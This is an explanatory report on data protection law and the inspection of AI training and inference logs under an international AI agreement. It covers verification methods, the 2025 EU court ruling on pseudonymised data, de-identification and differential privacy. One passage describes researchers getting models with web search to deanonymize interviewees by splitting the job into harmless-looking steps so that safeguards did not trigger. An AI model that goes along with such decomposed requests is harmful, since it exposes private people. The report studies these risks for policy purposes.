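# Data protection law and the inspection of AI training and inference logs

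## What inspectors would ask for and what the logs contain

An international agreement that limits AI development would need inspectors with access to records. Suppose the agreement lets a company run only approved models on a certain cluster of AI chips, and inspectors ask the company to prove that it complied. The most direct proof is in the cluster's inference log, which records the prompts, replies, times and account identifiers from each use of a model. Inspectors can re-run some of the logged prompts on the approved model and check whether it gives the same replies. But the log contains conversations that users did not expect a foreign official to read, including medical questions and draft contracts.

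Data protection and communications privacy law determines whether the company may show its logs to inspectors. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs almost any handling of information about living people. In the US, the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a 1986 statute, limits when providers may disclose their customers' stored communications and records. The US and China also each have rules against certain data reaching the other. How much these laws obstruct inspection depends heavily on which record the inspectorate wants and who will read it.

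### Why an agreement would need the records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes two tasks for inspectors. They have to confirm that the computing a company declares is what the company says it is, and they have to rule out undeclared computing. Logs matter for both tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" as a way to address undeclared computing. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors test the registry, and the company then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run.

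Some evidence involves no user data. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and the first two could start with little preparation. Their weakness is that they depend on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie. A company's own reports are weaker still. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, says that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. An inspectorate could therefore do some verification without logs, but probably not enough to satisfy rivals who distrust each other.

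The technology is not ready either. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume a difficult case, in which a treaty covers AI uses that involve personal, corporate and state secrets.

### Agreements and proposals in late 2026

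The US and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but press accounts of their recent understandings mention no inspections. At a Washington summit in September, they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). A week later, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six US technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military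 AI*, 2026). China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports a July agreement on a global AI organisation. Such an organisation could carry out inspections only if its members gave it the power to do so.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the US and China would restrict the scale of AI training, with verification as a key part. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. It also examines how to turn a governance goal into a concrete, checkable claim. This step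 matters a great deal for privacy because a narrow claim usually needs much less data to check than a broad one.

Some pressure also comes from inside the industry. According to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP itself recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. Engineers have started pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's own trial system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, and a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification mechanisms.

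### The records and the questions they answer

A training log records the configuration, the computing power used, the data batches and the checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). Besides training and inference logs, inspectors might ask for a cloud provider's account data, captured network traffic, or the logs of AI agents that a company runs for its own work.

| Record | Question it answers | Whose data it holds | Would less do? |
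|---|---|---|---|
| Training configuration and compute logs | Did the run stay under the agreed size and use permitted methods? | The company's trade secrets; logins of the engineers who ran the job | Usually. A total of operations or chip-hours answers the size question |
| Data batches | Did the model train on permitted material? | Anyone who appears in web pages, licensed text or reused conversations | Partly. Fingerprints identify the files; judging their contents takes a sample or an automated test |
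| Checkpoints | Did the declared run produce this model? | Mainly company secrets, though a model can memorise passages about people | Partly. Inspectors can replay a few segments of the run |
| Inference logs | Which model answered, and was the cluster only serving users? | Users, and the people they write about | For volumes and times, yes. For the model's identity, a small sample of full entries |
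| Cloud account and telemetry data | Who rented the chips, how many and for how long? | Customers, their contact staff and their patterns of use | Usually. The customer's identity and totals are enough |
| Captured network traffic | Did results of undeclared work leave the data centre? | Everyone whose data crossed the connection | Yes at first. Fingerprints, then the text of a sample |
| Logs of internal agents | Which model does the company's own research, and on what tasks? | Employees; the company's code and plans | For the model's identity, a sample. For the tasks, probably not |

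*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sorts checks by how deep they go. Compute accounting measures how much computation was used. Workload classification separates AI work from other work, or one stage of a model's life from another. Detailed workload verification examines the model or its training data, for example for material relevant to building weapons. Only this last kind of check sharply increases the need for personal data. If a treaty caps training compute, the inspectorate needs a reliable measure of that compute and has little reason to ask for anybody's prompts.

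Inspectors may also be able to classify workloads without seeing their content. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electrical current that an H200 chip draws during training, inference and non-AI work, including training episodes hidden inside declared serving. These recordings contain no names or text. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from such outside measurements to be difficult against a well-resourced state, though temporary access to the code would help. They find it more promising to restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside, which could carry text replies but not training spread across many such groups. Inspectors would then need physical access and monitoring, but no access to code.

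Questions about training data are harder to answer with numbers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a "training transcript" that a verifier uses to examine the data, the settings and the resulting models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which the developer periodically logs weight snapshots and data indices, and a verifier replays segments of the run to check whether they are consistent. Hash commitments, short fingerprints that prevent the company from swapping the files later, can establish which data it used but not what the data contains. A person, or a program that both sides accept, still has to open the files to find out whether they hold weapons research or posts from a patients' forum.

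Inference logs allow a more exact calculation of how little data an inspector needs. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that common inference software on NVIDIA chips reproduces a model's outputs to the last bit, except for a few routines that add numbers in a different order from run to run. The verifier has to know the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the company spread the work across chips, and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together). None of these facts is about a person. The verifier does not need the text of the other requests in the batch, because their wording never changed the output in the experiments, although their number often changed it slightly.

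For this test, the verifier needs the sampled prompt word for word. If the company removes identifiers before the check, for example by replacing a patient's name with a placeholder, the model receives a different input and the exact match fails.

The sample can be small, though. If a company misreports a share *p* of its records and the verifier re-runs *k* records chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 0.1% of records misreported and 3,200 sampled, that chance is about 96%. Catching misreporting of 0.01% with the same probability takes about 32,000 samples. Cankaya uses traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models and handles about two trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, at roughly 6,000 tokens per request. A sample of 3,200 requests would be about one in 100,000 of a day's traffic. But the sample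 is random, so people are included without any grounds for suspecting them, and some of them will have written about an illness or a crime.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which network taps send the inspectorate only fingerprints of the traffic, and the company keeps the underlying data in case of a later challenge. The company must keep that data for as long as the agreement requires, so it may store much more than it otherwise would, including conversations it would have deleted.

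Logs of internal agents involve few or no outside customers, but they may be the hardest for a company to give up. One of Amodo's example claims is that the model serving a company's internal AI research is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. Inspectors could settle that by replaying a sample. But if an agreement restricted automated AI research itself, they would need to know what the agents were working on, including what employees asked for, which code the agents changed, and what the results were.

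### Legal names for what is in the logs

Under EU law, *personal data* is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. An account number or a sufficiently detailed prompt can identify someone even without a name. *De-identification* means removing or replacing names and other identifiers. People may still be traceable afterwards, which has mattered in the dispute over ChatGPT logs in US copyright litigation. A record is *pseudonymised data* if linking it to a person takes additional information that someone holds separately, such as a key from codes to accounts. *Anonymous data* is data from which nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR does not apply to it.

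US communications law makes a different distinction, between *content* and *non-content records*. Content is the substance of a communication, such as a prompt or a model's reply. Non-content records are data about the communication or the customer, such as times, volumes and account details.

The US distinction between content and non-content does not match the EU distinction between personal and non-personal data. A list of which account used a model at what hour is non-content in the US but personal data in the EU. A prompt containing a company's secret chemical formula is content in the US even if it relates to no identifiable person and so is not personal data in the EU. The total chip-hours of a large cluster are not content and are not ordinarily personal data, which is another reason to start with totals.

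### Developers and cloud providers

The GDPR also distinguishes between a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. A developer that runs a consumer chatbot is normally the controller of its users' conversations. A cloud provider that rents out chips is normally a processor for any personal data its customers put on them. One company can have both roles. The cloud provider is the controller of its own billing records, and a developer that sells model access to businesses often acts as their processor.

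*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that cloud providers can likely use data they already have to measure how much computing a customer's workload consumes. They largely cannot check which model the customer ran, or on what kind of data, without looking directly at confidential code or data. A provider can therefore give an inspectorate account records and usage totals fairly readily. But it may be unable to read the customer's prompts, and even where it can, it does not decide what happens to them. An inspectorate that wants the prompts would often do better to ask the customer.

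### Who would read them

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a *lawful basis*, one of the six grounds in Article 6. Showing an inspector a log that contains personal data is a use. The requirements depend on who the inspector is, because making the data available to a recipient in a non-EU country or to an international organisation is also a *transfer*, and transfers must meet further conditions.

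Past arms control treaties give some indication of who the inspectors might be. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties inspecting each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from a new or existing institution 47.4% of the time. If a US-China deal followed this precedent, each state's officials would inspect the other's data centres. A wider treaty would be more likely to use inspectors from an international organisation.

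The findings of an *international organisation* are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutional inspectors have also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues extend this approach to AI with a monitoring network that collects power-grid data, chip export data, cloud usage patterns and voluntary telemetry, backed by site visits. Most of this data is not content, but it would be collected continuously, and some of it could describe identifiable customers.

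*Officials of a rival state* are the most sensitive group to give access to the logs. For thirteen years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the trucks leave, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Watching trucks revealed nothing about private citizens, but officials reading an inference log could learn who is ill, who is in debt and who works on what. Their government may have intelligence uses for all of it.

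A *domestic regulator* could read the logs under its own country's law and report only its conclusion to the other state, so that no logged conversation crosses a border. This arrangement is the easiest for privacy, but it is also the weakest form of verification because the other state has to trust the regulator, and states with that much trust would have little need for inspections.

A *private auditor* would work under contract, with duties of confidentiality, and could be a firm that both governments accept. It normally has no power to compel disclosure, so it sees only what the contract allows. If it decides independently which records to examine, and why, it may well be a controller with its own duties under the GDPR, rather than a processor for the company, despite the contract.

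## When EU law treats a log as personal data

If a company could remove enough detail from a log that nobody could realistically trace a person from it, the log would be anonymous and the GDPR would not stop inspectors from reading it. Whether a log is anonymous depends partly on who will read it. The EU's highest court confirmed this in September 2025, in a case about the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank.

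### Identifiable by whom

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person.

Recital 26 explains how to judge whether someone is identifiable. (Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. They are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles, which are.) The test counts every method that the controller or "another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including singling them out without learning their name. Whether a method is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. A log that was anonymous in 2020 may therefore no longer be anonymous, because software can now take clues from a paragraph of text and search the web for them.

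The words "another person" have caused a long dispute. If they mean anyone in the world, a coded log stays personal data for every reader as long as someone holds the key. If they mean someone whose help the reader could realistically get, the same log could be personal data for one reader and anonymous for another.

The Court of Justice of the EU first dealt at length with whether a log is personal data in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing their visitors' IP addresses. The addresses changed from one connection to the next, so only a visitor's internet provider knew who had used which address. The Court held that the addresses were still personal data for the website operator if it had legal means of getting the provider's information, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. A power in an inspection agreement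 to demand the missing information can therefore turn coded records into personal data, even before anyone uses that power.

### The coded comments sent to Deloitte

The 2025 case arose after the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular Español into resolution in June 2017. The resolution wrote down or converted the holdings of shareholders and some creditors. The SRB then had to decide whether it owed these people compensation, which it would if ordinary insolvency would have left them better off. It asked the accounting firm Deloitte for a valuation and invited the people affected to comment.

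According to the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments to the Single Resolution Board (SRB). They had registered with proof of identity and ownership, and later answered seven questions on an online form. Each comment received a random 33-digit code. The SRB staff who read the comments could see neither the registration data nor the key that linked codes to names. After removing duplicates, the SRB put the 1,104 comments about the valuation on a secure server for a small group of Deloitte staff. They saw the text and the codes, but only the SRB could connect a code to a person. The SRB kept the codes so that it could later prove, in court if necessary, that it had considered every comment. An AI inspectorate would want codes on log entries for much the same reason.

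The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions. The EDPS reprimanded the SRB in June 2020, then reviewed that decision and replaced it in November 2020. It still found that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB should have told people so, but it imposed no sanction because of the SRB's safeguards.

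The SRB sued, and in April 2023 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, annulled the decision. It held that the EDPS should have examined whether each comment related to its author and whether Deloitte could have identified that author. The EDPS appealed, supported by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The European Commission supported the SRB.

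On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment. It agreed with the EDPS that the SRB had handled personal data and had to tell people about Deloitte, but it rejected the regulators' broadest argument, that coded data is always personal data for everyone. It sent the case back to the General Court to decide a remaining complaint about good administration. The dispute arose under Regulation 2018/1725, which applies to EU institutions, but the Court said that the Regulation's definition of personal data is essentially identical to the GDPR's and must be interpreted the same way.

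### What the Court decided

The General Court had required the EDPS to analyse the content, purpose and effect of every comment before concluding that it related to its author. The Court of Justice held that this was unnecessary for a personal opinion, which is "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds it. Many prompts are opinions in this sense. If someone asks a chatbot to sharpen a complaint about her manager, the prompt relates to her as its author and, through its content, to the manager. A request for a bread recipe expresses no opinion, so it relates to an identifiable person only if its content, purpose or effect links it to them.

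The Court held that pseudonymisation can make data non-personal for a recipient if the recipient cannot reverse the pseudonymisation while the data is under its control. The pseudonymisation and other safeguards must also prevent the recipient from identifying people in other ways, such as by comparing the data with other sources. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key.

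The Court did not find that Deloitte met these conditions. The EDPS had argued that nothing prevented Deloitte from identifying the authors, but the Court could decide the case without resolving that point. The judgment therefore establishes that a recipient can meet the conditions, but it gives no example of a recipient that did.

Lawyers have read the ruling differently. *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* (Baker Botts) advises that organisations may treat coded data as non-personal only when nobody in the processing chain could realistically identify people. That seems too strict, since the SRB was in the chain and had the key. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) interprets the ruling better.

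The EDPB had warned that a relative approach would let companies share, publish and export coded data without restriction. In response, the Court of Justice held that people count as identifiable, both for a transfer to a third party and for that party's later processing, if it cannot be ruled out that the third party has reasonable means of identifying them. The Court relied on an earlier case about vehicle data, in which it had held that impersonal data becomes personal for a recipient who can identify people and, indirectly, for the controller who supplied it. An AI company therefore cannot argue that it shared only codes if the recipient can identify the people behind them.

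The duty to inform people, by contrast, applies when the controller collects the data, so the Court judged identifiability at that moment and from the controller's position. What Deloitte could do with the comments later made no difference. In the Court's view, the duty exists partly to let people decide whether to provide their data.

By this reasoning, an AI company that knows its users' accounts would have to list inspectors among the possible recipients in its privacy notice, even if the inspectors cannot identify anyone from the file they receive. Logs from before an agreement are a problem because those users had not been given such a notice. The law makes an exception for public authorities that receive data "in the framework of a particular inquiry" under EU or national law, but routine random sampling by an international body probably does not qualify.

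### The same prompt in three sets of hands

Suppose a company draws a random sample from its inference log, replaces account numbers with random codes and deletes IP addresses. It keeps the time and exact wording of each prompt, which inspectors need to replay it. In one prompt, a woman says she is the only vet on a named island and asks how to hide a tremor from her clients. In another, a man says his knee has hurt since he slipped on Tuesday's ferry.

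Anyone with a search engine can identify the vet. The Court of Justice cited an earlier case about a press release that did not name its subject, in which it had examined whether readers could identify the person using the internet. By that standard, her prompt is personal data for practically any recipient, and removing the account number achieved very little. The ferry passenger is harder to identify, so whether his prompt is personal data depends on who receives it.

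**A small technical inspectorate** might read the sample on an isolated computer, hold no other data about people, and report only whether the replies matched. To identify the passenger, its staff would need the ferry's passenger list, which nobody has a reason to give them, so his prompt is probably anonymous for them. But if the agreement lets the inspectorate demand the original account record whenever an entry looks suspicious, it would have legal means of identifying him under *Breyer*, possibly even if it had to go through a court or another authority to use them. An inspectorate that wants to hold anonymous data therefore needs to have no legal right to the identifying records, as well as no access to them in practice.

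**A state with intelligence services** may already have border records, commercial data and intercepted internet traffic. Even without a passenger list, it could compare the time of the prompt with records of who was connected to the service, at little cost relative to its resources. The sample is therefore personal data for such a state, and using inspectors from a technical ministry makes little difference if the ministry can pass the file on.

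**A private auditor** has fewer means of identifying people than a state but often more than a small inspectorate. It may have other clients in the same industry, including customers of the cloud provider under inspection, and its staff usually work with internet access. Its home government may also be able to compel it to hand over its working papers. The company would have to find out what other information the auditor holds and who can obtain its files before calling the sample anonymous.

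The file is identical in all three cases, but its legal classification depends on what other information each reader has or can get. For the company, the sample remains personal data because the company still has the accounts. The GDPR therefore still applies when the company draws and codes the sample, and the company needs a lawful basis for doing so.

A random sample of a few thousand prompts will almost certainly contain some like the vet's. A company could try to remove them, but it would have to recognise them all, and each removal would make the sample less random. It is safer to assume that any sizeable sample of unedited prompts is personal data for whoever reads it. The relative test is more useful for records that contain no free text.

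### What a ban on re-identification adds

The Court of Justice repeated that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, for example because the law prohibits identification or because it would take disproportionate effort. A legal ban can therefore help to make data anonymous for a recipient. The Council working paper *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) gives the example of Article 61(3) of EU Regulation 2025/327, which prohibits users of shared health data from re-identifying people. A law implementing an inspection agreement could impose the same ban on inspectors, backed by criminal penalties.

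The ban would make the most difference for the small inspectorate, where identification is already difficult and it would resolve the remaining doubt. It would make less difference in the vet's case, because an inspector from her island would recognise her without trying. It would probably make the least difference for a state with intelligence services, which could compare records inside a closed building without leaving any trace that the company or a European regulator could find. If nobody could detect a violation, a ban is weak evidence that identification is not reasonably likely.

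A contract is weaker than a statute because it binds only the parties, and a breach usually leads only to a claim for damages. It still counts as an organisational safeguard, and it can prohibit an auditor from combining the sample with other data or sharing it. The Mondaq commentary *EDPS v SRB* recommends a documented risk analysis for each data-sharing arrangement. For a log inspection, that analysis would have to cover the inspectorate's other data and the governments that can compel it to disclose data.

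Regulators' guidance does not yet fully reflect the Court's judgment. In its January 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, the EDPB took the position that coded data remains personal even if somebody else holds the key. The Court rejected that position as a general rule later that year. The Board was still finalising its guidance when the EU's member states began to debate changes to the GDPR, as IAPP reported in *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. A company that relies on the judgment today has no settled guidance on how much evidence a regulator will want.

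### Hashes, totals and checkpoints

Inspectors may accept a prompt's hash, the short fingerprint used in hash commitments, instead of its text. Computing the prompt from its hash is impractical, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the two hashes match. This works almost immediately for a short, common question but is hopeless for a long, unusual prompt. Mixing a random value into each prompt before hashing defeats such guessing if the company keeps the value secret.

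The hash of a user's prompt is ordinarily personal data for the company, because the company also holds the original prompt and the user's account. The EDPB's predecessor classed hashing as a form of pseudonymisation in a 2014 opinion. Whether the hash is also personal data for the inspectorate depends on the relative test. If the hash has a secret value mixed in and comes with no other data, it reveals nothing about anyone. Even if the inspectorate guessed the prompt correctly, it would learn only that somebody had typed it. The inspectorate learns more if the hash comes with an account code or an exact time.

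If the inspectorate can challenge an entry and the company must then produce the original with the account holder's name, *Breyer* suggests that the hashes were personal data for the inspectorate from the beginning, since it could have challenged any of them. No court has decided whether this reasoning applies to hashes. An agreement could reduce the risk by requiring the company to produce only the text, without the name, and by having someone other than the inspectorate read it.

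A total of four million requests on a Tuesday does not relate to any identifiable person, but a small total can. If a cloud customer is a psychotherapist who works alone, a daily count of her requests is information about her. Someone could also subtract one harmless total from another to find a third number, such as the usage of the only customer who left between the two reports. Withholding small counts and fixing the categories in advance prevents most of these problems.

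A model checkpoint consists of billions of numbers, but it may still count as personal data because models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data. The EDPB did not adopt that as a general rule. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to look at each case. A model must pass two tests to count as anonymous. The likelihood that someone can extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone can obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Both tests take account of all the means reasonably likely to be used.

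A checkpoint from which an inspector can recover a passage about an identifiable patient would not be anonymous. Inspectors with the weights can recover such a passage more easily than the public because they can query the model without filters or usage limits, retrain it not to refuse requests, and, if they also have the data batches, check what it memorised. Testing only the public chatbot would therefore not show that the checkpoint is anonymous in an inspector's hands. The hash of an entire checkpoint file avoids this problem because nobody could guess the weights and the hash does not relate to a person.

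### The attempt to rewrite the definition

In November 2025, two months after the judgment, the European Commission proposed adding a recipient-relative test to Article 4(1) as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. If that organisation passed the information on, it would not become personal data for that organisation merely because the recipient might be able to identify the person. The proposal would also let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal data for certain organisations.

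The provision on later recipients would have mattered most for inspections. It would have let a technical inspectorate hold coded records outside the GDPR even if they might later pass to a government better able to identify the people in them. The GDPR would still have applied to any government that could identify those people itself.

IAPP reported that the EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion in February 2026, arguing that the Commission should not decide by implementing act what is no longer personal data, because that determines what data protection law covers. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Several governments also had doubts. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of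 GDPR* describes delegations that saw the revision as a substantial change to the law. The first compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, removed the revision.

By June, part of the idea had returned to the Council's draft as a separate Article 29a on pseudonymisation. A Council of the EU note, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), describes an added paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to a third party who can identify the people in it. That is the situation of an inspectorate that reports to a state. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that the Council moved further towards the Court's position in a September version, in which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual. The general definition stayed the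 same.

Ambassadors discussed the package on 7 October 2026 without adopting it, then agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October. According to White, the position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a relative definition backed by a new article. These descriptions are compatible because the existing definition is already relative in the way the Court explained. Supporters of the Commission's version thought the reforms had been weakened. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that what remained of them had largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance.

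None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its position, and it had not done so by late October. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo. In March, EU leaders asked for agreement on all pending packages of this kind before the end of 2026, but such an agreement now looks very unlikely. Until a new text takes effect, companies have to apply the current Article 4(1) as the Court interpreted it in 2025.

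## How well conversation logs can be de-identified

Before inspectors read a log, a company can delete the account details, replace the names in the text, release only summaries of what people discussed, or report totals with a small random error. Removing more information protects users better, but inspectors also learn less about the company. Recent experiments suggest that the milder methods protect users less well than expected, because language models have become good at working out who wrote a text.

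### Removing and replacing identifiers

The fields the system fills in for each log entry, such as the account number, IP address and time, are easy to deal with. The company deletes them or swaps the account number for a random code, and may round the time to the nearest hour or day.

The text of the prompts and replies takes more work. Software first searches for anything with a fixed format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. A named-entity recogniser then marks words that name people, places and organisations. The company replaces each marked word with a label such as "PLACE" or with an invented name of the same kind. Invented names give more protection than labels when the software misses a real name, because readers cannot tell it from the invented ones around it. The island vet's question about her tremor would now come from the only vet on "PLACE", and most readers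 could no longer trace her, though her clients might still recognise her.

The company also has to decide whether to keep the same code on all of one user's conversations. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users for researchers. It had replaced usernames with numbers but kept each person's searches together. User 4417749 had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. Within days, two New York Times reporters had combined clues from several searches to identify the user as Thelma Arnold, a widow who lived in Lilburn. OpenAI (2025) cited the episode in a court filing against the New York Times as evidence that de-identification cannot guarantee anonymity.

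If AOL had given every search its own number, the reporters could not have used the numbers to group one person's searches. An AI company can number each conversation separately, but inspectors could then no longer see whether one customer had spread a forbidden project over hundreds of sessions.

### What language models can work out from the rest

People include personal details in requests where a company might not think to look for them, such as requests for translation or code editing. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined public collections of chatbot conversations, including WildChat, whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. It found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, probably because people paste in whole letters and files. It also found many conversations about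 sexual preferences or drug use that contained no name or number for a filter to catch.

Even after a filter removes the details it catches, most of the information may remain. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested this by giving an attacker a few harmless facts about a person and measuring what else the attacker could learn from the cleaned records. Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical case descriptions.

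Newer experiments try to find the person's name. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave 24 of the scientists' interviews to ordinary language models with web search. With only a few prompts, the models linked six of the interviews to specific scientific publications, and so to their authors. The models' safeguards did not prevent this because Li split the job into steps that looked harmless on their own.

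In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process of identifying pseudonymous users from their posts. A language model reads an account's posts and lists clues to the author's identity. A search program finds the most similar profiles in a pool of candidates, and the model compares the best ones with the posts and either names a match or reports none. The researchers tested this by linking accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, and by matching two halves of the same person's Reddit history. When they set the system so that 90% of its matches were right, it found up to 68% of the people it was looking for, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

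Forum histories and long interviews contain more clues than most chatbot conversations, and the system could only find people who had a profile in the pool. A request for a bread recipe is still anonymous in practice once the account details are removed. But someone who spends an hour discussing a specialised project with a chatbot is probably about as easy to identify as Li's scientists, and inspectors would be most interested in conversations like that.

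### Summaries instead of conversations

Inspectors may not need to read conversations if they only want to know what people use a model for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the first well-known system for this. Anthropic's model Claude reads each conversation and writes a short description without identifying details. The system groups similar descriptions, and Claude gives each group a title and a summary. Groups with too few separate users or conversations are then dropped, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information. On nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

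According to an updated court filing by OpenAI (2025), the company de-identified a million messages for its study *How People Use ChatGPT*, and nobody on the research team could read them. Software sorted the messages into categories instead.

Anthropic also used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam with nearly identical prompts, so an inspectorate could probably detect forbidden work spread over enough accounts. It would be much less likely to detect a single customer doing such work, because Clio drops small groups to protect individuals.

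The protection also has no mathematical guarantee. It depends on a model following its instructions every time and on each group containing as many different people as it appears to. An attacker who knows roughly what a person asked could open several accounts and submit similar conversations, raising a group that would otherwise contain only that person above the minimum size.

### Differential privacy

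Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, offers a guarantee, but only for certain kinds of answer. It adds enough randomness to a published result that the result would look almost the same with or without any one person's data.

Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's records, and let *M* be a method that computes a randomised result. *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

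Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A small *ε* means strong protection, since the two probabilities must then be almost equal.

Suppose 412 users of a cluster asked for help with protein design in March, and inspectors want that number. One user can change the count by at most one, so to achieve *ε* = 0.5, the company adds a random number from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell-like curve) with scale 1/*ε* = 2. The reported count will be within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Seeing the report can increase an inspector's odds that a particular user was among those counted by a factor of at most *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. An inspector who thought the chance was 50% could revise that estimate to at most 62%.

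This limit holds whatever else the inspector knows, so it protects people equally well against an intelligence service and a small technical inspectorate.

The protection weakens with every question. Ten separate counts at *ε* = 0.5 add up to *ε* = 5, and the same inspector's confidence could then rise from 50% to above 99%. An agreement would have to set a limit on the total *ε* and specify who may use it. Protecting users who appear in the data many times also requires more noise, unless the company counts each of them only once.

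The method cannot reveal a rare violation either. If exactly one user did something forbidden, a random error of up to 6 hides it by design. If the company generates the noise itself, it could report a false total and blame chance for the difference, so inspectors would need some way to check the calculation.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, combined differential privacy with topic summaries in a system called *Urania*. It uses private methods to group conversations and select keywords, then builds each summary from those keywords. Unlike Clio, it doesn't rely on a model to leave out private information, but the added noise makes its summaries less detailed. Xin and colleagues found that applying differential privacy to the text of a record reduced the attacker's success but made the text much less useful, a greater loss than Urania's.

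| Method | What inspectors can still find out | What they can no longer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting account fields | Which model gave a reply; what the user asked for | Whether several accounts or sessions belong to one customer |
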